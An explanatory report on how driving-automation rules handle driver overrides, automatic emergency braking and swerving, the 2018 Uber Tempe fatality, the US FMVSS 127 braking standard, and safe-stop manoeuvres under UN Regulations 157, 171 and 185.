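A proposed amendment to the UN braking rules would go further than suppressing a single input. Its new paragraph 5.3.4 would let manufacturers disable the braking controls while an automated driving feature is active, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The site's summary labels the rule Regulation 86, but the contents, such as compressed-air lines to trailers, match Regulation 13, which covers the brakes of buses, lorries and trailers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), UN expert groups aimed to have 93 proposed amendments to existing rules ready for adoption in June 2026. This proposal was probably one of them.

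Other parts of the proposal give the automated system the information a driver would need. The braking system must send its warnings and any detected faults to the automated system before the feature starts. Vehicles that people can also drive must still pass brake tests in manual mode.

Permission to disable the brake pedal under the braking rule does not override the rules for automated driving. The vehicle has to meet both, so a lane-keeping system approved under Regulation 157 must still let the driver's braking take priority. The permission is more useful for a driverless bus that keeps a pedal so that staff can move it around a depot, because a passenger in the front seat could otherwise press the pedal by accident and stop the bus.

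Disabling the brake pedal is harder to justify in a vehicle with a fallback user than in one without. If the automation fails to detect a lorry, the person best placed to prevent a crash cannot brake. A disabled pedal is also more dangerous than a missing one, because the user may waste the last second before a crash pressing it.

Some vehicles will have no pedals. UN working groups have created two subcategories of automated vehicle, X and Y, with relaxed requirements for manual controls. GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* (2025) describes draft changes to the braking and steering rules for these vehicles, including baseline requirements for any manual controls that remain. A related proposal, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, exempts the two subcategories from provisions on manual driving controls but gives other automated vehicles no general exemption, so a manufacturer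 could not remove the pedals simply by fitting an automated driving system.

The argument from responsibility does not apply to a vehicle without pedals, since nobody on board is responsible for driving. Passengers may still notice something the system has missed, such as smoke or a person trapped in a door. A button for requesting a stop would let them act on this without steering, and the vehicle could stop where it is safe.

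### When an override leaves part of the system running

Overrides can cause mode confusion because they often change only part of the system's state.

Under Regulation 171, a system that is on may be either active or in stand-by. An active system is assisting the driver, while one in stand-by is not generating any control output. A system in stand-by is either passive, meaning that it is within its limits and could resume assistance, or inactive, meaning that it is outside its limits or some other condition prevents it from assisting. A driver who sees that her system is "on" therefore doesn't know whether it is steering.

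The system may also keep controlling only steering or only speed, in which case UNECE notes that assistance temporarily drops from Level 2 to Level 1. Suppose a driver steers around a pothole and the lane centring goes into stand-by while the speed control stays on. The car still holds its speed, which feels like assisted driving, but the system is no longer keeping it in its lane.

| What happened | What the driver may believe | What may be true |
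|---|---|---|
| She braked with her hands off the wheel at Level 3 | The system is off | It is still steering and has issued a takeover request |
| She pressed the accelerator at Level 2 | The car will still brake for traffic | Her foot is overriding the speed control |
| She steered around a pothole at Level 2 | Lane centring has resumed | It is still in stand-by |
| The system suppressed her swerve at Level 3 | She is driving | The system is driving |

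The two Level 2 mistakes are more dangerous than the first Level 3 mistake. At Level 3 the system compensates for the driver's error by continuing to steer and warning her, but at Level 2 she may leave a task undone because she believes the car is doing it.

Without a common standard, the same tap on the brake may have a different effect in a different car, so consistency between makes would help. In its introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE suggests a common standard for modes, signals and ways to override, so that drivers can prepare for different makes. For automated driving, the UN drafting group has common interfaces on its list for the next phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

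The problem gets harder as assistance systems become more capable. In the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the council's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, argues that the latest Level 2 rules dangerously blur the line between assistance and automation. This is an advocate's judgement, not an experimental finding. But supporters of the rules also need to provide evidence. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in January 2026 China's representative asked why Regulation 171 needed such frequent amendment and whether anyone had evidence that its earlier versions were safe enough.

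### What experiments can show about mistaken overrides

Direct experimental evidence on accidental overrides is scarce. To judge a steering threshold, a researcher would need to know how often accidental knocks to the wheel exceed it and how often deliberate steering fails to reach it. Manufacturers must justify their thresholds when they seek approval, so they should have some of this information, but they do not have to publish it to get approval.

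The takeover experiments offer indirect evidence that a threshold of force and duration cannot tell good inputs from bad ones. Some drivers made needless full stops in Gold and colleagues' experiment and exaggerated steering corrections in the Leeds simulator. These drivers meant to brake or steer, but did it badly. The threshold only separates deliberate inputs from accidental knocks, so it would have let most of these inputs through.

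These drivers were also responding to a handover. A driver who overrides the system by choice may have watched the traffic for longer and may act more calmly, or may be reacting to a sudden fright. Regulation 157 already requires a data recorder that can show how the driver and the system interacted. If manufacturers pooled those records, researchers could count how often drivers override a system and then immediately switch it back on, which would reasonably suggest that the override was accidental.

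### Falling back from automated to assisted driving

Germany and the United Kingdom want the new automated driving rules to allow a fallback from automated directly to assisted driving, which Regulation 157 forbids. In May 2026 the drafting group listed these transitions among the existing provisions that needed amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A driver who takes over on an open motorway may well switch on her assistance system a few seconds later, going from automated to manual to assisted driving in less than a minute, with a different duty in each. The proposed direct change from automated to assisted driving would spare her one transition. It would also keep the car in its lane during the first seconds after the handover, when her steering is likely to be poor.

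The main objection to keeping lane centring on after the driver takes over is that it removes a test of whether she has really done so. Without it, the car soon drifts if she is not paying attention, which gives both her and the system a clear signal. With it, the car follows the same smooth path whether or not she is attentive, so the system has to rely on cameras, which miss a driver who is still thinking about the film she was watching. She is also now responsible for supervising the system, although the car feels exactly as it did before.

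Whether the driver gets Level 2 assistance after a handover should depend largely on the reason for the handover. When a traffic jam clears, the Level 3 system may have reached its maximum speed while all its sensors are working and the road ahead is ideal for Level 2. Assistance could then be a real help. If heavy rain has hidden the lane markings, an assistance system that uses the same cameras will probably struggle too. Near an exit, the assistance system may not be able to handle the slip road.

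A cautious rule would allow the change to an assistance system only when that system is well within its limits. It would also require the driver to choose the change by a separate action after she has taken the wheel, so that she never ends up supervising the system by default. The October 2026 proposals on what makes a user "suitably engaged" could supply some of the conditions. They would require her to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transition, and they would allow her gaze to move between several relevant areas.

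## When the vehicle takes control in an emergency

A driver can override the system only if she notices the danger in time. If she hasn't, a takeover request may come too late, because she needs time to respond and the car then needs time to slow down. A car travelling at *v* metres a second and braking at *a* m/s² can stop short of a stationary obstacle only if it starts braking at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. At 130 km/h, with hard braking of 8 m/s², that is 2.3 seconds. The average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was 2.7 seconds, so the request would have to come about five seconds before the collision at 130 km/h and about 3.6 seconds before it at 50 km/h.

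If the request comes later, the driver might still swerve or reduce the force of the impact. But if the collision is less time away than her takeover time, only the vehicle can act before it happens.

In an emergency intervention, the vehicle takes control from a human driver, as when the commuter's car braked for her near her exit. In an emergency manoeuvre, an automated driving system that is already driving brakes or steers harder than usual, and the system keeps control. Interventions are harder to judge because the software has to predict what the driver is about to do. The commuter, for example, may have seen the stopped car and been about to change lanes. An automated driving system follows its own plan, and a fallback user who is watching a film is unlikely to act.

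### Automatic emergency braking, stage by stage

Automatic emergency braking uses radar to measure the distance to an object and how fast the vehicle is closing on it, and a camera to help identify the object as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The software tracks the object, predicts whether its path will cross the vehicle's and calculates the time to collision.

If a collision looks likely, the system warns the driver. If she doesn't react, many systems brake partially, which slows the car and alerts her, and then brake fully. If she brakes too gently, the system can add braking force. In 2021, the US Congress passed a law requiring new cars to alert the driver to an imminent collision and to brake if she fails to, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration,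 the US vehicle-safety regulator.

The table shows a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h on a dry road. The timings are invented but plausible. The warning comes 2.5 seconds before the collision and partial braking 1.4 seconds before.

| Distance to the vehicle | Speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 60 km/h | Warning |
| 23 m | 60 km/h | Partial braking at 4 m/s² |
| 17 m | 54 km/h | Full braking at 9 m/s² |
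| 4 m | 0 km/h | Standstill |

On a wet road that limited braking to 5 m/s², the same car would hit the vehicle at about 27 km/h. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the car would have only about a fifth of its original energy at impact. Braking is therefore worthwhile even when it can't prevent the crash.

The system releases the brakes when the danger has passed or the driver takes over, for example by pressing the accelerator firmly. If the car has stopped, the system typically holds it in place for a moment, after which the driver must control it. The system returns control without issuing a takeover request or checking that she is ready. She may be shaken and stationary in a live traffic lane, with little time to realise that the car will not move off by itself.

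### Steering away from a collision

Corrective steering makes small, brief adjustments while the driver steers, for instance to counter a gust of wind or nudge a drifting car back into its lane. Emergency steering intervenes more strongly, moving the car around an obstacle or away from another vehicle. Regulation 157 requires emergency steering, where fitted, to stay available after the automated driving system switches off.

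The case for steering instead of braking gets stronger as speed rises. Moving a car two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, while the time needed to stop grows with speed. At 30 km/h, the car needs about 4 metres to stop and 7 to swerve. At 130 km/h, it needs 81 metres to stop and only 32 to swerve. The two distances are equal at about 51 km/h. These figures leave out the distance the car needs to straighten out after swerving.

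Steering is also more dangerous than braking when the system is wrong, because a needless swerve may take the car into another lane. The driver may also resist a movement she doesn't understand, since her hands are usually on the wheel.

### The emergency manoeuvre in Regulation 157

Paragraph 5.3 of the United Nations text requires an automated lane keeping system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre when there is an imminent collision risk, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. For a stationary obstacle, the risk becomes imminent *v*/10 seconds before the collision, where *v* is the vehicle's speed in m/s. This is 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h and 3.6 seconds at 130 km/h. Below about 98 km/h, less time remains than an average driver needs to take over. At 130 km/h, an average driver would reach the brake about 0.9 seconds before impact, far too late to stop.

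The system may brake as hard as the car can, steer, or do both. It must normally stay in its lane while steering. To cross a lane marking, it needs enough information about the traffic in front, beside and behind, and crossing must be at least as safe as braking. It must not hit anyone else or force another driver to brake harder than they can manage. If the danger was within the system's detection range before it became imminent, the system must aim to avoid crossing the marking. This gives manufacturers a reason to make the car brake early instead of relying on a late swerve.

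For a car that cuts in at a lower, steady speed, the regulation specifies when the system must avoid a collision. The time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, must be greater than

*v*<sub>rel</sub> / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v*<sub>rel</sub> is the difference in speed. The first term is the shortest time to collision at which the car can start braking at 6 m/s² and still avoid contact, and the second allows for a short delay. If the other car is 10 metres a second slower, the limit is 1.2 seconds. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Few human drivers, and almost no fallback users, could respond so quickly.

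The requirement for pedestrians is weaker. When the vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting someone who walks across in plain view, but at higher speeds it only has to use strategies that reduce the potential for a collision.

The emergency manoeuvre must continue until the risk has gone or the driver switches the system off. If the car has stopped, its hazard lights come on, and they go off automatically if it drives away again. The regulation requires only a visual signal for the manoeuvre, whereas a takeover request also needs a sound or vibration. That is reasonable, since the driver doesn't have to do anything and will probably notice hard braking anyway.

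### How likely a crash has to be

The software cannot be certain that a crash is coming. It has to act on an estimate, *p*, of the probability of a crash if nobody intervenes. Let *F* be the harm of a needless intervention and *C* the harm of a crash the system failed to prevent. If the system intervenes, and intervening always prevents the crash, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it does nothing, the expected harm is *pC*. Intervening is better when

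*p* > *F* / (*F* + *C*)

If a needless intervention does 1 unit of harm (*F* = 1) and a crash does 9 (*C* = 9), the threshold for intervening is a 10% probability of a crash. If a system intervened ten times at exactly that probability, about nine interventions would be needless, and together they would do as much harm as the one prevented crash would have done. Even a well-designed system can therefore irritate its driver.

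The formula also explains why systems respond in stages. Suppose a needless warning does 0.1 units of harm and warnings prevent half of crashes. The expected benefit of a warning is then 0.5*pC*, and the threshold for warning falls to about 2%. A system can therefore warn on weak evidence and save full braking for stronger evidence.

The values in the formula are hard to estimate. Crashes are rare, and most alarming approaches end with the driver braking or steering a little late, so estimating *p* requires predicting what the driver will do. Waiting improves the estimate but leaves less room to brake, since a car at 50 km/h travels four metres in 0.3 seconds.

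*F* depends on the traffic behind. Needless braking may do little harm on an empty road, but it could kill someone if a lorry is close behind. It can also lead the driver to switch the system off, which removes its protection in later emergencies. *C* depends on the car's speed and on whether it would hit another vehicle or a pedestrian. Weighing the two harms is partly an ethical judgement, because they may fall on different people.

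Records of past interventions are hard to interpret. If a car brakes on its own and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one, or the driver may have been about to avoid it herself.

### Crashes prevented and needless braking

Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing crash rates in cars with and without the system. In January 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, published a study covering 98 million vehicles. It estimated that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning cut crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49%. The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models, which suggests the technology improved.

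The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less certain. The same study estimated a 9% reduction in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes overall but no detectable benefit on unlit roads at night.

There is no comparably good figure for false braking. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking during driver assistance, from a group of about 416,000 Teslas. Complaints do not give a rate, because many drivers never complain and others may complain about braking that was justified. Researchers therefore know much more about the crashes these systems prevent than about *F* or how often drivers experience it.

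### The US emergency-braking rule

The same gap affects Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The lower speed limit for automatic braking is 6.2 mph (10 km/h), according to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*. NHTSA forecast that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

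The rule also includes track tests for false braking, in which a car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. Passing them shows that a system can handle two known causes of false braking, but gives little indication of how often it will brake needlessly on ordinary roads.

Carmakers objected to the rule. As Harris and colleagues report, the head of their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, said it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February.

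The complaint about frustration reflects a real technical difficulty. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 9 m/s² must start braking at least 1.5 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. A driver could still avoid the collision by swerving two metres as late as 0.9 seconds before impact. A system that has to avoid all contact must therefore sometimes brake while the driver still has time to steer around the obstacle, and some drivers would have been about to do so.

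On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031 for major carmakers, and from September 2030 to September 2032 for small manufacturers. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head said the technology had progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The public has 60 days from formal publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change.

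Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because about 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. That figure shows that the basic technology is widespread, but not that existing systems can meet the new standard. The group's stronger argument is that it is odd for the government to delay the braking rule while speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking to avoid crashes.

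### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own experimental automated driving system. An employee in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

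The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. That was ample time to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the Volvo's path |
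| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the Volvo's path |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the Volvo's path |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Partly in the Volvo's lane; system plans to steer around it |
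| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the Volvo's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds as gradual slowing is due to begin |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | – | Operator starts to steer |

The software discarded an object's previous positions each time it reclassified it. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

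When the system detected the emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the second had passed, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding a deceleration of 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of 5 m/s³. Braking within those limits could not prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually. The design did not allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe.

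The false-alarm argument was weak by this point, because the system had already spent a second checking and the hazard was still there. But ending the delay would not have been enough. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, within the original jerk limit, would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 38 km/h.

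The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to a pedestrian. Even so, the NTSB concluded that switching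 the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

### A human as the emergency brake

Uber's design assumed that the operator would brake in an emergency. Some evidence supports that assumption. In a police test at the site, an officer driving slowly could see from 194 metres away a colleague standing in for the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

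But the operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

The operator's working conditions made this kind of failure more likely. She had driven the same loop 73 times in automated mode, and a few months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The company could check for phone use on video but rarely did. Even so, these checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

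An earlier event on the same trip shows that a prompt alert would have helped little. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert issued when the system recognised the emergency, she would have taken over nearly two seconds after the impact.

Relying on a human to prevent the crash can greatly raise the threshold for intervening. If the human has a probability *h* of preventing it, the harm the system can expect to prevent falls from *pC* to *p*(1 − *h*)*C*, and the threshold rises to *F* / (*F* + (1 − *h*)*C*). With *F* = 1 and *C* = 9, a human who succeeds 95% of the time raises the threshold from 10% to 69%, so waiting for more evidence looks sensible. If the operator could prevent a crash only during the 66% of the time when she wasn't looking down, the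 threshold would be about 25%, or lower if she sometimes failed while looking up.

Similar reasoning partly justifies late intervention in ordinary cars, because their drivers are already steering and usually brake for themselves. It does not apply to a fallback user watching a film, for whom *h* is close to zero in the last two seconds. For an assistance system, *h* depends on how well the driver supervises, and designers should not assume that it stays high just because the rules require the driver to watch.

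Before it resumed testing, Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, kept Volvo's system active and made the software retain an object's earlier positions. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Braking at only about 2.3 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car in time, so better prediction would have prevented the emergency.

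### Objections to giving the vehicle this authority

False alarms are the most practical objection, and a low error rate can still produce many of them. Suppose each car brakes needlessly once every 200,000 km. A driver who covers 15,000 km a year would experience this about once in 13 years, but ten million cars driven that distance would do it 750,000 times a year. Most would be harmless, but some would cause crashes.

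Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed action suppression, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). For ordinary cars, the large reduction in rear-end crashes is good evidence that automatic emergency braking does more good than harm overall. There is no comparable evidence for emergency steering, and a needless swerve is more dangerous than needless braking, so a system should require stronger evidence of a coming crash before it steers.

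Some drivers also object to a machine overruling them. Automatic braking can spoil a safe manoeuvre, such as when a driver deliberately closes in on a slower car before overtaking. But her freedom to take risks is a weak reason to let her car hit someone else. The intervention is also brief, and she would usually have wanted it. The objection is stronger if she cannot override braking that she knows is mistaken, so a firm press of the accelerator or a deliberate turn of the wheel should normally end the braking. Regulation 157 allows a narrow exception, in which the system can suppress a driver's input that would itself cause a crash.

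UNECE states in its introduction to Regulation 171 that drivers always remain responsible for controlling a vehicle with assistance systems, including those that help to avoid collisions. Yet if a car's system brakes for a shadow and a lorry hits the car from behind, the car's driver has no chance to prevent the braking. Holding her fully responsible would break the principle that responsibility requires some ability to influence what happens. Recording when the driver and the system each braked would help investigators reconstruct the crash.

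Assigning responsibility would still be difficult if the vehicle were kept from acting in an emergency. In Tempe, the system left emergency braking to the human operator, but the NTSB traced the crash to several parties, citing the operator's distraction, Uber's poor risk management, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did.

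## Should a vehicle be required to stop when its warnings are ignored?

After an emergency intervention, the human normally continues driving, but a driver who is asleep or unconscious can't. If the driver responds to none of the warnings, the car can keep driving, switch its system off or stop. UN and Chinese rules require some systems to stop, while US federal rules leave the choice to manufacturers.

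The argument for requiring a stop has four premises:

1. An unanswered warning is evidence that nobody in the car is fit to drive.
2. Driving on without a competent driver is dangerous.
3. A controlled stop is less dangerous.
4. Some manufacturers will not provide a controlled stop unless the law requires one.

### What an unanswered warning shows

A long silence makes it more likely that a driver is asleep or ill, but most silent drivers may still just be slow, because far more drivers are alert than asleep. Suppose that five in every 10,000 drivers who receive a takeover request are asleep or ill and never respond, and that the rest have a median takeover time of 2.5 seconds, with the skewed distribution used earlier. After ten seconds, about 33 drivers have not responded, and 28 of them are just slow. The chance that a silent driver is asleep or ill is therefore about 15%.

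The evidence that a driver is asleep or ill gets stronger as the car slows down. Braking from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds, and the warnings stay on throughout. In this example, nearly all the drivers who were just slow to react would respond before the car stopped, and there would be about a 95% chance that a driver who still hadn't responded was asleep or ill. A driver who is slow to react can take over at any point during the stop, so starting it on weak evidence does little harm.

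The vehicle may detect no response for other reasons. A driver may think she has already taken over, or ignore a warning she considers mistaken, or a broken sensor may fail to register her response. In the first two cases she may be fit to drive, so the first premise is too strong. The argument can instead rely on the weaker premise that nobody has taken over the driving. The broken sensor is an exception even to that premise, because she may already be driving.

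### Whether driving on is dangerous

The second premise is most convincing for assistance systems, which may miss a hazard while the driver isn't watching the road, as happened in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024.

With a Level 3 system, continuing to drive becomes dangerous mainly when the car leaves its operational design domain or the system develops a fault. If the system issues a takeover request only because the driver has fallen asleep, the car might be able to continue for many kilometres.

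There are two reasons for a car to stop when its driver ignores the warnings: the system may need the driver to take over at short notice later, and the driver may be ill and need help. Neither requires the car to stop as soon as possible. Regulation 157 sets no deadline for a safe stop, so a manufacturer can let the car look for a better place.

### Whether stopping is safer, and whether manufacturers would provide it anyway

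The BlueCruise crashes are also evidence against the third premise. All three people killed were drivers of stationary cars, one of which had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. A safe stop can leave a car in the same position. Whether stopping is still the lesser danger depends on where the car stops, how long it stays there and how badly it would drive if it continued.

The older rules on lane centring in Regulation 79 are a useful comparison for the fourth premise. If the driver keeps her hands off the wheel, the rules allow the system to warn her and then switch itself off. If she were asleep, the car would soon leave its lane. A manufacturer could meet those rules without fitting any kind of safe stop.

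Some manufacturers, however, have acted without being required to. In the mid-2010s, for instance, Volkswagen began selling a function that stops the car if the driver is unresponsive. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity gives other companies a reason to follow. But voluntary adoption leaves some cars without the function, and the people an uncontrolled car might hit had no say in which car its driver bought. A requirement should also add only a modest cost to a car with an assistance system, because the car can already steer and brake. The argument for a requirement is weaker for cars without powered steering assistance, which would need new equipment.

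### The safe stop in Regulation 157

Paragraph 5.5 of the United Nations regulation sets out the safe stop, or "minimum risk manoeuvre", that follows an unanswered takeover request or a severe failure.

The system must aim for the stopping place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances. The regulation's examples are an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's current lane. If the car can't change lanes, it stops in its current one. If it can't detect the lane markings, it must follow a suitable path based on the traffic and the road.

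The system may brake harder than the usual limit of 4 m/s² for a very short time to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure. The hazard lights come on when the safe stop begins and, once the car has stopped, stay on until somebody turns them off. During a lane change, the indicators replace them so that drivers behind can tell which way the car is going.

The system should not normally start a lane change in the first three seconds of the stop. It may start sooner if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end, or if the lane change would be no riskier than an ordinary one. The car should slow down before changing lanes if this reduces the risk. If the hard shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop across the lane marking.

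The regulation accepts smaller gaps during a safe stop than in ordinary driving. If a vehicle is approaching in the target lane, the necessary gap is

Δ*v* × *B* + Δ*v*² / (2*A*) + *v* × *C*

where *v* is the speed of the car changing lanes and Δ*v* is how much faster the other vehicle is going. *B* is the time before the other driver starts braking, *A* is how hard she must brake and *C* is the gap in seconds that must remain.

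Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h and the vehicle behind is 36 km/h faster, with *B* at 0.4 seconds. In an ordinary lane change, *A* is 3 m/s² and *C* is one second, so the car needs a gap of about 43 metres. In a safe stop towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, *A* is 3.7 m/s² and *C* is half a second, so 29 metres is enough. The smaller gap makes it easier to leave a busy lane but demands more of the driver behind. There is little public evidence on how such lane changes turn out in real traffic, so it is hard to judge whether the regulation balances these two effects well.

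### Warnings and stops in assistance systems

Regulation 171 limits how long an assistance system may wait for an inattentive driver. The table shows the times for a driver who looks away from the road at 130 km/h and never looks back. These are the latest times allowed by paragraph 5.5.4.2.6 of UNECE's original 2024 text, and a manufacturer may design the system to act sooner or skip a stage.

| Time since she looked away | Distance travelled | What happens |
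|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 181 m | The system asks her to look at the road |
| 8 s | 289 m | The request gets stronger, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | 469 m | An alert tells her to take control immediately, without assistance |
| 18 s | 650 m | The system begins to stop the car |
| About 27 s | About 813 m | Car at a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |

The time limits are longer if the driver watches the road but takes her hands off the wheel. The vehicle must make its first request within 10 seconds, make a stronger one within 20 and begin to stop within 30.

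These are maximum waiting times, while Regulation 157 sets a minimum. The difference makes sense because an assistance system may fail to detect the next hazard while it waits. Even so, 650 metres is a long way for a car to travel with nobody watching the road.

The Risk Mitigation Function, an emergency function defined in Regulation 79, steers and brakes the car to a safe stop when the driver is unavailable. Regulation 171 requires the assistance system to activate this function at the end of the warnings. If the assistance system can start lane changes by itself or after the driver confirms them, the Risk Mitigation Function must also be able to change lanes on a motorway. It must move the car towards a slower or emergency lane where possible and safe.

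A simpler system that only keeps the car in its lane does not have to change lanes before stopping, so it may stop in live traffic. Requiring every car to change lanes would reduce that danger, but the cars would need side and rear sensors. Manufacturers of cheaper cars might drop the assistance system instead of adding the sensors.

### Regulation 185, China and the United States

The equivalent of a safe stop in the draft Regulation 185 is a fallback to a mitigated risk condition, but the drafting group has not settled all the details. A paper the United Kingdom submitted in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raises open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risks and what must happen afterwards. It lists a failed handover as one reason for a fallback, along with collisions, faults, remote shutdown and leaving the operational design domain.

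The countries that proposed clearer handover rules that month, together with the European Transport Safety Council, also want the system to go straight to the fallback if there isn't enough time for a handover. That would avoid a pointless takeover request. How the fallback should differ between features with and without a fallback user is also unresolved. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts recommended in April removing an explanation of one provision because the drafting group had not fully explored those differences.

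The reporting rules have a more serious gap. SAE International pointed out that the text does not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place, or a conflict with other traffic during the fallback, as long as the vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the proposal, adds that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. Regulators need these reports to test whether stopping is safer than driving on, because without them a car that stopped just beyond a blind bend could count as a success.

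According to 蔺, China's GB 44721-2026 sets requirements for when and how a Level 3 or 4 system must carry out its minimal-risk strategy. Outside testing bodies will check systems on tracks, on public roads and in simulation. The standard covers only automated driving systems, so it does not require a driver-assistance system to stop the vehicle.

In the United States, no federal safety standard requires a car to stop when its driver ignores warnings. The emergency-braking rule deals with imminent collisions, so a driver asleep on a clear road does not trigger it. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving and is accepting public comments until July 2027. The update may cover communication with the user and the abilities a system should have, but manufacturers do not have to follow the guidance. States can go further. California's vehicle code, for example, calls for an autonomous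 vehicle to be able to stop completely if its technology fails and the operator does not take control.

### A stop from 130 km/h

Braking at 4 m/s² in its own lane stops the car sooner than driving to a safer place. The table assumes that the car starts in the lane beside the hard shoulder and has already waited for the driver to respond. To reach the hard shoulder or the refuge, the car slows to 80 km/h at 2 m/s² before changing lanes. The lane change takes five seconds, and the refuge is a kilometre away.

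| Stopping place | Time to standstill | Distance | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane | 9 s | 163 m | Traffic arriving from behind |
| Hard shoulder | 18 s | 375 m | The lane change, then traffic passing close by |
| Refuge | 46 s | 1,000 m | A longer drive without a driver |

The driver directly behind can usually cope with a stop in the lane. If she follows two seconds behind at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², she stops 18 metres short of the car. With a one-second gap, she has to brake at about 4.5 m/s², which is firm but well within what a normal car can do on a dry road.

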